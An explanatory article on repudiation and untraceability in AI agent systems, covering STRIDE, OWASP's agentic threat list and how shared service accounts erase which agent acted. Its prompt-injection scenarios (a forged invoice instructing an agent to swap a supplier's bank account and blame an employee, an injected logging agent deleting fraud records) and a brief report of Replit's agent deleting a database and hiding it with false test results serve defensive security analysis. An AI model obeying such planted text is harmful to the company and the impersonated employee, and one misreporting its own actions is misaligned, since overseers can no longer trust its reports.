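# Repudiation and untraceability in AI agent systems, and the part played by shared service accounts

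## What repudiation means when software acts

In computer security, repudiation means denying an action when the available evidence cannot prove the denial false. A clerk who deletes a file and then blames someone else has repudiated the deletion if nobody can prove the clerk did it. Engineers first described the problem with human users in mind, but it also applies to AI agents, software that uses a language model to choose steps and carry them out through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. An agent can change a customer's record or send money on its own. If the action turns out to be wrong, someone may have to show which agent took it, for whom and on what authority. That can be impossible even if every system kept a log, for instance when several agents share one account and the log records only the account's name. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of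 software security risks, calls this failure "Repudiation and Untraceability" in its catalogue of threats to AI agents.

### The R in STRIDE

Much of the vocabulary comes from STRIDE, a list of six threat types that Microsoft drew up so its developers could look for weaknesses in a design before building it. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out the list in *The threats to our products*, a memo for the company's product teams. The letters stand for spoofing (passing for someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted).

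The memo used the word "repudiability" both for a user doing something forbidden that nobody can trace and for a user denying a wrongdoing when nobody can prove otherwise. The two often go together, but an action is untraceable whenever nobody can follow it back to its actor, whether or not anyone denies it. One of Kohnfelder and Garg's examples is a user who deletes sensitive files, perhaps inadvertently, on a system that does not audit access to them. X.800, a standard from the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), defines repudiation more narrowly, as one party to a communication denying that it took part.

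Kohnfelder and Garg also wrote that repudiation becomes possible when someone bypasses the logging, uses a spoofed identity, or tampers with the log. In each case the record is missing or false. A shared account creates a case they did not list, in which the log is complete and genuine but its entries still fit several possible actors.

*STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each threat with the property it violates. Spoofing violates authentication, and repudiation violates non-repudiation. In another post for Microsoft, Shostack wrote that "denial" would be a simpler name than "repudiation" but would have spoiled the acronym. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* (2005) illustrates non-repudiation with a parcel. The customer signs on delivery, and the vendor keeps the signature in case the customer later claims that nothing arrived.

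The customer can still deny the transaction, but the receipt gives a third party, such as a court, grounds to reject the denial. In that sense, a record can have the property of non-repudiation. Some official definitions are stronger. *Non-repudiation*, a glossary page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists eleven definitions. They range from a signature service that helps a third party determine whether a given entity signed a message to an "inability to deny responsibility for performing a specific act".

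### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

Authentication establishes who is calling, authorisation establishes what that caller may do, and attribution establishes who did a particular thing, usually after the fact. For an agent, attribution means identifying which agent performed the action, on what authority, and for which principal (the person or organisation it acts for). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution more broadly, as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome, but that is hard to do without first knowing who acted.

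Suppose three clerks in an office share the password to a single login called "accounts". On Tuesday one of them uses it to change a supplier's bank details. The purchasing system confirms that the password is correct and that "accounts" may edit suppliers. It then accurately logs that "accounts" changed the bank details of supplier 4471 at 14:02. A week later a payment goes astray, and all three clerks say they never touched the record. Authentication and authorisation both worked, but nobody can tell who made the change, and the log cannot clear the two clerks who are telling the truth.

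Microsoft's *Repudiation*, a training unit for developers, suggests asking, "Can I tie every action to an identity?" In this office the literal answer is yes, since every action ties to "accounts", but three people share that identity. The office therefore has an audit log but no traceable identity. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), treats "traceable identity" and "auditability" as separate principles for managing agents.

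### One tool call, from request to log entry

Software usually logs in through a service account, an account that belongs to software and not to a person. Suppose that Maria, who works in purchasing, asks her company's agent to update supplier 4471's bank details from a letter the supplier has sent. Products differ in the details, but the action typically runs like this:

1. Maria's request starts an agent run, one execution of the agent on one task. The agent software sends the language model her request and the letter, along with a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes.
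2. The model produces a short piece of structured text: the name of a tool, say `update_supplier`, with the supplier's number and the new bank account. The model has no connection of its own to the supplier database. This text is all it contributes.
3. The agent software reads the text and runs the tool's code. The code needs a credential, so it obtains an access token, a usually short-lived credential that a program presents to a system to gain entry. The token identifies the service account, `svc-purchasing`, and sets out what that account may do.
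4. The code sends the request to the supplier database with the token attached. The database is the target system, the system on which the agent acts. It checks that the token is genuine and still valid, checks that `svc-purchasing` may edit suppliers, and makes the change.
5. The database writes a log entry: `2026-10-06 14:02:11 svc-purchasing UPDATE supplier/4471 OK`.
6. The result goes back to the agent software, which hands it to the model as input for the next step.

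The entry doesn't include Maria's name or anything about the run or the letter, because the request to the database contained only the change and a token for the service account. The agent software may well keep its own log with these details, but an investigator then has to match the two logs, and the company that runs the agent also controls the log that could clear or implicate it.

### What an attributable record contains

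Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, supply most of a definition. Their main concern is scientific fraud, so they want a record that ties the numbers in a paper to a computation that actually ran, and that the paper's author cannot later alter or deny. A revision of the paper extends the idea to agents. Each designated action gets an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the action's inputs and outputs, and the action's position in the session. No party can later deny or alter any of these undetected.

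The guarantee covers only the designated kinds of action, which someone chooses before the session starts. The software commits each entry before the action takes effect, so an agent cannot take a designated action without leaving a record. Where an agent creates sub-agents, each entry names both the agent that acted and the top-level agent. The binding uses hashes and digital signatures.

Each part of the definition answers a question an investigator of Maria's case would ask. Recording the agent's identity avoids the problem of the three clerks. The inputs and outputs show what the agent read and which bank account it entered. The position in the session shows whether the agent read the letter before making the change, and reveals whether anyone has removed or moved an entry.

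Keita and Homan do not include the principal on whose authority the agent acted. That may be reasonable in a laboratory, where the researcher who runs the agent is normally the person it works for. In a company, one agent may serve hundreds of people in a day, and a record that traces a change only as far as the agent does not show which of them wanted it. The principal therefore has to be a fourth element.

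Other work arrives at the same requirement. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a design for a national agent-identity layer in China, splits accountability into two links that a legal proceeding has to join, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to the principal. The design's guarantee covers only interactions that the agent signed or that carried its credentials. For anything else the agent causes, investigators have to rely on conventional evidence. A much more general standard, control AU-10 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), calls for evidence that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action (Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* reproduces the text). That wording already fits an agent, and it assumes that the agent is acting for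 someone.

The log entry from the supplier database does badly against the four elements:

| Element | What it lets an investigator establish | What Maria's database entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent acted | The service account only |
| Inputs and outputs | What the agent worked from and what it did | The operation and the supplier's number, without the new bank details or the letter |
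| Position in the session | What came before and after, and whether an entry is missing | A time |
| Principal | For whom the agent acted, and on what authority | Nothing |

*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agent systems, also calls for the record to separate the agent that planned an action from the agent that executed it, and to list the rules the system checked at the time. When several agents work in a chain, that separation could determine who is at fault. *SARC* also warns that a workflow that reduces its steps to "the agent decided X" still has something that looks like an audit log, but the log no longer distinguishes a delegated decision from one the agent made on its own.

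### What a signature proves

A record may hold all four elements and also carry a valid digital signature. The signer's software creates the signature by computing a value from the message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the value and that the message has not changed since. Cryptographers came to call this result non-repudiation, and lawyers objected.

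McCullagh and Caelli give the fullest statement of the objection in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (2000). A successful signature check shows that someone or something used the private key, but not that the key's owner did so or meant to. A Trojan horse could copy the key from the owner's disk and leave no trace. They also objected that the technical meaning of non-repudiation moves the burden of proof onto the alleged signer or removes the right to dispute the signature altogether. If someone disputes a paper signature, the party relying on it generally has to prove it genuine, and even a genuine signature can fail if the other side obtained it by fraud or undue influence. McCullagh and Caelli thought neither side could produce the necessary evidence unless the signing took place on a trusted computing system that independent evaluators had checked for unauthorised access to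 the key.

Internet engineers have since accepted some of this. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, quotes two definitions from RFC 4949, a glossary of internet security terms. "Technical non-repudiation" is the assurance that a verified signature came from the corresponding private key. "Legal non-repudiation" is how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. Even full proof of control would not settle a case, because a signer can admit the signature and still plead duress, incapacity or mistake. The column concludes that non-repudiation is a result a court reaches afterwards, never a feature an engineer can build in. That seems right as law, but it is no argument against better records, since the column also accepts that some methods of attribution are better than others.

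An agent's signature is weaker evidence of human intent than a person's signature on a contract, which the person at least had the chance to read. Maria approved a task, and the software worked out the individual calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates key-holder non-repudiation, which engineers can reliably achieve, from intent non-repudiation, which would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect and which remains an open problem. Suppose the supplier's letter contained a prompt injection, hidden instructions that the agent read and followed, and that these instructions supplied a thief's bank account. The agent's signature on the change would still be valid, and more cryptography could not show whether Maria intended it. The paper suggests either asking a human to confirm consequential actions or proving formally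 that the action falls within the original instruction. Confirmation would leave a record of Maria approving that particular account number, but the agent would have to wait for her.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it, and any liability must fall on someone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) starts from the position that an agent generally acts for a legal person. It says the law must be able to determine, for every act, who that person is, whether the authority existed (including any authority that one agent passed to another), whether the person had legal capacity, and what rights and obligations follow. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes routing an agent's actions through a legal entity called an "A-corp", but investigators would still trace a signature back through the chain of delegation to a human principal.

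Lawmakers dealt with a simpler version of this problem before language models existed. Under Article 13 of the UN's Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which McCullagh and Caelli reprint and criticise, a message counts as a person's own if it came from a system they had programmed to operate automatically. Australia rejected that article, and its Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 binds people only to messages sent with their authority. Maria's company would struggle to disown the change under the UN rule, while under the Australian one the dispute would depend on what she or the company had authorised.

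In practice, the denials come from people and organisations. The company may say its agent never sent the request, and the agent's signature is good evidence against that. Maria may say she never asked for that bank account. To test her claim, an investigator needs a record of what she told the agent to do.

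## Where OWASP places repudiation, privilege compromise and identity spoofing

Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) is one of seventeen threats in OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide for people who build and defend agent systems. Two others also concern who did what. Privilege Compromise (T3) covers attackers who get an agent to use access it should not have, and Identity Spoofing and Impersonation (T9) covers attackers who pass for an agent or a user. One incident can easily involve all three, but OWASP lists them separately and recommends different controls for each.

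John Sotiropoulos of the IT company Kainos and Ron F. Del Rosario of the software company SAP led the work. Most of their contributors came from security and software companies, with a few from banks, and the reviewers included staff of NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The first version came out in February 2025 with fifteen threats. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added abuse of the protocols agents use to talk to each other (T16) and compromise of the software supply chain (T17), but the group left in an early passage explaining why supply chains need no threat of their own.

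The list is a consensus among experts, who drew on earlier work by NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), academics and vendors. They did not count incidents or estimate how likely each threat is, so the guide is not evidence of how often companies fail to trace an agent's actions. The threat numbers are labels, so T8 is not necessarily rarer than T3.

### The three entries compared

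| | Privilege Compromise (T3) | Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) | Identity Spoofing and Impersonation (T9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Attackers exploit badly managed permissions, often inherited roles or wrong settings, to do what they have no right to do | Nobody can trace or account for an agent's actions, because of thin logging or opaque decisions | Attackers get past authentication by posing as an agent, a user or an outside service, or by stealing an agent's long-lived identity |
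| Scenarios | An attacker talks an agent into temporary administrator rights and keeps them; an agent's reach across systems carries an attacker from HR data to Finance data; a rogue agent inherits legitimate credentials | An attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete; an attacker sets off a security agent's actions in ways that leave little in the log; logging failures leave a regulated company with an incomplete audit trail | Injected text makes an agent send malicious email in a user's name; an attacker creates fraudulent accounts through an HR agent; a rogue agent copies a trusted agent's behaviour; a malicious agent changes its identity to suit each platform; an attacker acts as another user, who takes the blame; an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token and uses it across company services |
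| Main mitigations | Narrow permissions, checks at the moment of access, monitoring of role changes, audits of privileged operations, no delegation between agents outside approved workflows | Comprehensive and signed logs that nobody can alter, richer metadata, real-time monitoring | Validation of identities, trust boundaries, least privilege (no more access than the task needs), a second model that watches for unusual behaviour |
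| Place in the decision path | Step 3, tools | Step 1, agency and reasoning | Step 4, authentication |
| Playbooks | 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 |

OWASP's definitions of privilege compromise (T3) and identity spoofing (T9) both start with an attacker, but poor logging alone can cause repudiation (T8). In OWASP's third scenario for T8, logging fails without any attack, and the company cannot show whether its agent followed the rules.

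Nobody in T8 denies an action, although the entry is named for repudiation. The closest match to repudiation in the older sense is the T9 scenario "Incriminating Another User", in which the victim would truthfully deny an action that the log attributes to them.

### The decision path

OWASP groups the threats under six questions so that a team can work out which ones apply to its system. The questions are whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, relies on authentication, needs people in order to function, and works with other agents. For each yes, the team considers the threats listed under that question. Repudiation (T8) comes under the first question, privilege compromise (T3) under the third and identity spoofing (T9) under the fourth.

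T8 is connected with reasoning because, as OWASP points out, an agent's reasoning and execution can follow several paths, often in parallel, which makes careful logging difficult. When an ordinary program makes a strange change, an engineer can usually read the code to find out why. With an agent there may be no such code, because the model chose the step during that run, so the investigator depends on whatever someone saved from it.

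The placement can also lead a team to miss T8 when the threat still applies. OWASP notes that agent software ranges from hard-coded workflows to systems in which the model decides everything. Suppose Maria's company switches to a hard-coded workflow that reads the supplier's letter, has a model extract the account number and writes it to the database. The system no longer determines its own steps, so a team that follows the path literally skips the first question and never reaches T8. The fixed sequence removes most of the opaque reasoning, but the missing name is as much of a problem as before because the database still logs the change under `svc-purchasing`.

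### The playbooks

OWASP's six mitigation playbooks also separate repudiation (T8) from privilege compromise (T3) and identity spoofing (T9). Playbook 1 covers T8 together with manipulation of an agent's goals and deceptive behaviour. Its first two steps mostly concern those other threats, and only the third is about traceability. That step calls for cryptographic logging, audit trails that nobody can alter, real-time detection of anomalies in the agent's decisions, and a record of each time a person overrides the agent. The identity controls, which include cryptographic verification of agents' identities, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, are in Playbook 4, which covers T3 and T9 but does not list T8.

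Maria's company might well give Playbook 1 to the team that runs its logs and Playbook 4 to the team that runs its accounts. The logging team would sign every entry in the supplier database's log and make the log impossible to alter. The accounts team would shorten the life of the tokens for `svc-purchasing` and remove permissions that no agent uses. These are real improvements, but the log would still give `svc-purchasing` as the actor.

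Verifying an agent's identity naturally implies that each agent has its own, but Playbook 4 never states that two agents must not share an account. A hurried team could therefore verify the shared account and consider the job done.

Several of Playbook 4's own controls also depend on good attribution. To catch impostors, OWASP recommends tracking each agent's behaviour over time and flagging activity that does not match its history. If five agents share an account, the history available from the target systems mixes all five, and an impostor can pass as normal much more easily. A report-writing agent that suddenly edits supplier records should stand out, but not if another agent on the same account edits them all day. OWASP would have had good reason to list T8 in Playbook 4 too.

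Playbooks 3 and 5 also contain useful logging advice, though neither lists T8 among the threats it covers. Playbook 3, on tools, says to log all of an agent's tool interactions in enough detail for a forensic investigation. For a changed bank account, that is probably the most important logging instruction in the guide, and a team that looked up only T8 would miss it. Playbook 5, on human oversight, repeats several of Playbook 1's logging controls.

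### Where the shared account would fit

In its text on T8, OWASP attributes the threat to insufficient logging, opaque decisions, a lack of action tracking and the difficulty of reconstructing what an agent did. The text does not mention shared accounts. "Enriched metadata", one of the recommended mitigations, could include the agent's identity, but OWASP does not specify that. Readers have to infer the connection to shared accounts from other parts of the guide.

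OWASP discusses non-human identities, which are the accounts, keys and certificates that software uses to identify itself. It observes that agents often use these identities to reach databases and cloud services, and that they may lack the session-based oversight that comes with a human login. It warns that privileges and tokens could be misused as a result, and that agents can inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or a service token. Both warnings concern what the agent might do. Inheritance also affects the record of who acted, because an inherited token alone does not show the target system that a different program is now presenting it.

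T3's rogue agent scenario comes closer to describing a shared account. An attacker creates an agent that inherits legitimate credentials and then steals data or makes unauthorised transactions without detection. The legitimate holder and the rogue agent now use the same credentials, so they in effect share an account without the company's knowledge.

OWASP makes the connection to accountability explicit only in T9. Version 1.1 describes attackers who steal an agent's formal, persistent identity, such as one issued through Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. With the agent's token, an attacker can call company systems directly, bypassing the chat interface and its safeguards. OWASP says such access "undermines auditability and accountability". The log correctly records which credential was used, but the agent it belongs to did not take the action.

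A shared account causes the same confusion even when nobody has stolen the credential, since every program that presents it is entitled to use it. OWASP does not make this point, possibly because its guide covers only threats that are new with agents or that agents change, and leaves general security problems to its other lists. Companies were sharing service accounts long before language models, so OWASP may have considered the practice outside the guide's scope. But agents do change the problem. An investigator can often guess which of two conventional programs on one account took an action, because the programs usually have different, predictable jobs. That is harder with two agents that have the same tools, since both may be able to take any action the account permits.

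### T8 in three example systems

The guide ends with threat models for three imagined systems, and T8 appears in all of them.

The first is a copilot, an assistant connected to an employee's email, files and calendar and to internal company systems. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the copilot follows them. T8 here is a lack of evidence, because without a log of the copilot's actions the company can neither detect the compromise nor investigate it. In the same threat model, OWASP's example for T9 is a copilot that corrupts customer records while acting under the user's identity. That case is worse for the employee, because the log records the copilot's actions under their name.

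In the second system, language-model agents manage home security cameras. An attacker erases the records of unauthorised access, so nobody detects the break-in. The third system is an automated workflow for employees' expense claims, with a separate agent for logging. The attacker uses prompt injection to make that agent remove fraudulent transactions from the log. This is the most interesting of the three examples because the agent that keeps the records can itself be manipulated. A log that only accepts new entries would block this particular attack, because the agent could not delete anything, whatever instructions it received.

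In each example, the record is missing or someone has removed part of it. OWASP gives no example in which the log is complete and accurate but records the action under an account that several agents share. A team that used the three models as a checklist would test whether its logs exist and whether an attacker can alter them. It could pass both tests and still be unable to tell which agent changed supplier 4471.

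### A threat of its own, or a consequence

T8 does not obviously belong in a list of threats. Untraceability is a state of a company's evidence, usually caused by something else. OWASP's examples support this view. In the camera model, the T8 example is an attacker who erases logs of unauthorised access, and the Tool Misuse (T2) example is an attacker who tricks the agent into clearing its intrusion logs. These could be the same event. In the copilot and expense-claim models, the trouble starts with a prompt injection, which OWASP treats elsewhere as manipulation of the agent's goals (T6). On this view, a company that dealt properly with the other threats would have little left to do about T8.

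That argument fails for a company in which nothing has gone wrong with permissions or authentication. Suppose three agents edit supplier records. Each has exactly the permissions it needs, and nobody has stolen a credential or posed as anyone else, so T3 and T9 are fully under control. But the agents share one account, as the three clerks shared a login. If one agent misreads a letter and enters the wrong bank details, the company may not know which agent to switch off or which of its other changes to check. OWASP's scenario of the regulated company with failing logs also describes harm without an attacker.

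STRIDE also lists repudiation as a separate category, although OWASP did not build its guide on STRIDE, which it considers rooted in traditional vulnerabilities. The Cloud Security Alliance has added a category called "Lack of Accountability" to STRIDE. Since STRIDE already covered repudiation, the addition makes most sense if accountability can fail even when nobody denies doing anything.

For someone designing a system, the case for a separate heading is stronger, because a team can finish its work on T3 and T9 and still have actions it can't trace. But the opposing view is right about causes, since an engineer can do little with a "T8" entry in a company's risk register until someone adds what broke the trail. A missing log, an altered log and a shared account need different fixes, and OWASP's advice on T8 mostly covers the first two.

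### One incident under three headings

Suppose the company runs three agents on `svc-purchasing`. One edits supplier records, one matches invoices to orders, and one writes a weekly spending report. The reporting agent only needs read access, but the account can also edit supplier records because the first agent needs to.

A thief sends an invoice that contains hidden text, written as if it were a message from Maria. The text includes instructions for any agent that reads it to replace supplier 4471's bank account with the thief's and to write "requested by Maria" in the comment field. The reporting agent reads the invoice while preparing its report and makes the change.

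This incident counts as privilege compromise (T3) because the agent used a permission that its job did not require. It is also identity spoofing (T9), because the thief impersonated Maria and left a comment that implicates her. Repudiation and untraceability (T8) applies too, because the database's log records an account that three agents share, and the only human name in the record is false. The hidden instructions would also count as a fourth threat, goal manipulation (T6).

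The overlap matters less than what happens when the company tries to repair the faults one at a time:

- **Removing the edit permission.** This would have stopped the theft, but it would also stop the first agent from working. The company cannot restrict the reporting agent alone while all three share an account.
- **Checking that requests come from Maria.** This would have stopped the thief too. An honest mistake by any of the three agents would remain just as hard to trace.
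- **Signing the log.** The entry would be harder to forge, but it would still name only `svc-purchasing`.
- **Giving each agent its own account.** If nobody also trimmed the permissions, the theft would still succeed. The log would then name the reporting agent, although it would not show who had really asked for the change.

Separate accounts are the only item on this list that helps under more than one heading. They make it possible to record which agent acted and to give the reporting agent read-only access. OWASP's grouping makes this hard to see because it puts logging and permissions under different steps.

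### The 2026 Top 10 and the "attribution gap"

Alongside version 1.1, OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, which it describes as the work of more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) does not include repudiation among the ten entries, which are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents.

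Much of T3 and part of T9 carry over into the third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes it as privilege escalation and impersonation between agents, made possible by cached credentials, inherited roles and delegated access that nobody intended. Sotiropoulos treats traceability as a defence, advising readers to log everything with its provenance and never to run agents without telemetry. Someone who saw T8 as a consequence would treat it in roughly this way. The treatment may also reflect the format, since a list of ten dangers built around real attacks has less room for a failure that often involves no attacker.

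Real incidents are as hard to classify as the invented one. In 2025 an attacker planted a destructive instruction in the code repository of Q, Amazon's coding agent. The taxonomy lists this under supply chain compromise, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate tool misuse. Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and then produced false test results that hid the failure. The taxonomy also lists this incident under supply chain compromise, while the Top 10's launch post lists it under rogue agents. Neither uses it as an example of untraceability, although an agent that misreports its own actions is a good reason to keep records that the agent does not write.

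Identity vendors often use the phrase "attribution gap" to describe ASI03. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, the risk comes from a mismatch between identity systems built around human users and the way agents work. An agent without a distinct, governed identity acts in an attribution gap, according to the same source, which makes true least privilege impossible. Auth0 uses the phrase for agents that borrow human credentials or reuse tokens cached from an earlier session.

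PointGuard AI concludes that a system that cannot tell two agents apart cannot give them different rights. That conclusion concerns permissions rather than records, but the same fault also leaves an investigator unable to tell the agents apart afterwards, so the phrase describes a real problem. PointGuard AI also writes that incidents in 2026 have repeatedly confirmed the entry, but it names none. The launch post cites a named incident for several of the ten entries, but not for ASI03.

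Sotiropoulos's slide also explains ASI03 in terms of authority, as an agent inheriting more of it than it should have. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the site where developers store code. During a handoff between tasks, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that coordinates the work. An attacker sends that second agent a crafted request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate power for someone who lacks that power. The example fits T8 equally well, because GitHub would presumably record the deletion against the coding assistant's token, and an investigator who started from that record would examine the wrong agent first.

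An early draft of ASI03 did mention tracing. In a proposed edit on GitHub, Kellen Carl, one of the taxonomy's contributors, wrote that the theft of one long-lived token can give an attacker "direct, persistent, and often untraceable access". The sentence is about stolen credentials, as is the passage in T9.

OWASP's Non-Human Identities Top 10 (2025), which is not specifically about agents, covers shared accounts in its entry on reuse (NHI9), where several applications work under one identity. The entry's main concern is that an attacker who takes the credential from one application can use it to get into the others. The next entry (NHI10) covers people who log in with an account meant for software. It deals directly with accountability, because a reader of the log can no longer tell whether the person or the program acted. The same problem arises with `svc-purchasing`, where a second agent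 takes the person's place.

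## How a shared service account removes the agent from the record

When several agents use `svc-purchasing`, the supplier database receives only the account's name and the requested change, so its log can't show which agent made the request. A company can end up with this arrangement without deciding to, because each step toward it saves someone a little work.

### From one pilot to twelve agents

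Suppose Maria's company starts with a pilot. An administrator creates `svc-purchasing`, gives it permission to read and edit supplier records, and puts the account's secret in the agent's configuration. As long as only one agent uses the account, a reader of the log can tell from the account name which agent acted, but not for whom.

The pilot goes well, and another team builds an agent that matches invoices to orders in the same database. That team can apply for a new account and set up its credentials, or it can copy a configuration that already works. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) suggests that shared accounts may become a practical shortcut when the proper route takes days. The report presents a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents. Of the respondents, 23% said that setting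 up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days of work, and another 20% said four to ten.

Agents can end up sharing a service account without anyone deciding that they should. On Google Cloud, a virtual machine can automatically use the project's default service account if its creator does not specify another, so twelve agents on twelve such machines in the same project would share one account from the start. Depending on the organisation's settings, that account may be able to read and modify every resource in the project.

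The database treats each new agent as it treated the pilot. It authenticates the account, checks its permissions and logs its name. More detailed database logs could capture the whole request, including the new bank details, but would still not identify the agent. Google Cloud warns its customers about the same limit. Its audit logs record which service account changed or read something, but not which application used the account, so customers whose applications share one may be unable to trace activity to the right application.

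The agent software could add the agent's name to each request, for example in a comment field. That would help with honest mistakes, but the database could not check the name, just as it could not check the thief's "requested by Maria", because each agent can prove only that it holds the account's credential.

### A constructed example with 12 agents and 40 employees

The numbers in this example are invented. By October, Maria's company runs twelve agents on `svc-purchasing`, and any of 40 employees can use any of them. Someone changes the bank details of supplier 4471, and the database logs:

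`2026-10-06 14:02:11 svc-purchasing UPDATE supplier/4471 OK`

Any of the twelve agents could have made the change for any of the 40 employees, so without other records, the log line could refer to any of 12 × 40 = 480 pairs of agent and employee. Giving each agent its own account would leave 40 possible pairs. If the line also showed the employee, only one pair would be possible.

Even 480 is an undercount, since it includes only the agents and employees the company knows about. The log entry could also have come from a developer who kept a copy of the secret after the pilot, or from anyone who stole it.

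An investigator can start by checking which tools each agent had. If only five of the twelve had a tool that could write to supplier records, the number falls to 5 × 40 = 200. This check requires a record of each agent's tools on 6 October. It also cannot rule out an agent with a general database tool, which can send any command the model writes.

Timestamps narrow the possibilities much further. Suppose the agent software kept a simple list of runs, with the agent, the employee, and the start and end times of each. Employees start 120 runs an hour, and a run lasts four minutes on average, so an average of 120 × 4/60 = 8 runs are open at any moment. The investigator goes from 480 pairs to about eight runs, but those could involve eight different employees, seven of whom had nothing to do with the change.

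Clock differences add more candidates. If the two systems' clocks may disagree by up to a minute in either direction, the investigator has to consider every run open at any point in a two-minute window. Two runs start each minute and each stays open for four minutes, so there are about 2 × (4 + 2) = 12 candidates.

Retries can do more damage because they can take the responsible run off the list. For example, the agent software sends a change to the database, gets no answer and closes the run. The request is still in a queue, and the database carries it out three minutes later, when the responsible run is closed and eight unrelated runs are open.

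### Running the agent again

The investigator could instead rerun the task with each candidate agent and see which one changes the bank details. This often works with conventional programs, which normally do the same thing when given the same input, but agents are less repeatable. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent might edit the record in one run and ask Maria for confirmation in the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording, and it distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to do it consistently over repeated trials.

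The inputs may have changed too. The supplier's record now contains the new account number, more letters have arrived, and the model's provider may have updated the model.

If everything could be restored exactly, an agent with a 26% chance of making the wrong change each time it received this letter would still have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of behaving properly in all ten of ten independent re-runs. Ten clean re-runs would therefore be evidence that the agent didn't make the change, but not proof. A re-run that reproduced the change would show that this agent could have made it, but another agent with the same tools and the same letter might make it too.

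### Why scripts could share an account more safely

Sharing an account was more tolerable when the programs were fixed scripts, because their code was also a record of what each one could do. Suppose the twelve agents on `svc-purchasing` were scripts instead. The investigator searches their code for a command that writes to the bank details field and finds it in only one. The other eleven could not have made the change, so the investigator can identify the responsible script without needing script logs. If the company keeps old versions of its code, the investigator can also check what each script contained on 6 October.

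Searching the agents' code would reveal very little, since all twelve may run the same program and let the model choose the steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that agents also let outside text affect their later decisions and hand parts of a task to other agents. An agent could therefore have done roughly anything that its tools and credential allow.

Sharing a service account was never entirely safe for scripts. Google's warning is about ordinary applications, and searching the code can't show who made a change if two scripts write to the same field or a person logs in with a script's secret. Still, if a company has shared accounts among scripts for years without trouble, that gives it little reason to expect the same once agents use them.

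### API keys, borrowed logins and sub-agents

The same loss occurs with other kinds of credential, such as API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with each request. *Authorization Architectures* describes static keys as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. A shared key can leave even fewer clues than a shared service account. When a program uses short-lived tokens, the system that issues them may log where each token request came from, but a program with a static key makes no such requests.

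Keys are also easy to copy. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports a survey of 1,000 IT, security and engineering employees in the United States. A quarter said they put secrets such as API keys directly into code, scripts or configuration files, and 23% said they sent them to teammates through Slack, email or another messaging tool. Anyone with a copy could have produced the log line. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* lists this as a threat, because an attacker with the key can use the service account to hide their identity.

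With a borrowed employee account, the agent presents Maria's own login and the database sees only her:

`2026-10-06 14:02:11 maria UPDATE supplier/4471 OK`

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as if the user had made it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) considers this worse than giving the agent a service account. A reader who takes the log line at face value will blame Maria for something an agent may have done. The line still looks like an improvement because it contains a person's name and fits only 13 possibilities (Maria herself, or any of the twelve agents acting as her). The doubt about who acted also helps a dishonest employee. If Maria had typed in a friend's account number herself, she could say that the agent did it and the log could not prove her wrong, which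 is repudiation in the original sense of the word.

An agent can even use the login of someone who has nothing to do with the task. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tests this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps and users. The experiment puts the logins of 99 users into a shared store of notes, which the agent searches for anything relevant to its task. Harm occurs when the search returns another user's login, the agent then uses it, and the account changes as a result. The paper multiplies the rates of these three steps to get an overall rate of harm. The agent usually knows whom it is serving when it saves a login, so it could record the owner in the note if the designer chose to keep that information. If an agent used another user's login to change supplier 4471, the log might show an employee who neither made nor requested the change.

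The same problem can arise within a single agent, which may split a job among temporary sub-agents, one to read the letter, one to check the order history and one to update the record. If they all inherit the parent's credential, the log attributes all their actions to the parent. *Authorization Architectures* points out that information can be lost at each handoff. The parent summarises the user's request and gives a sub-agent only part of it, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on, but not the user.

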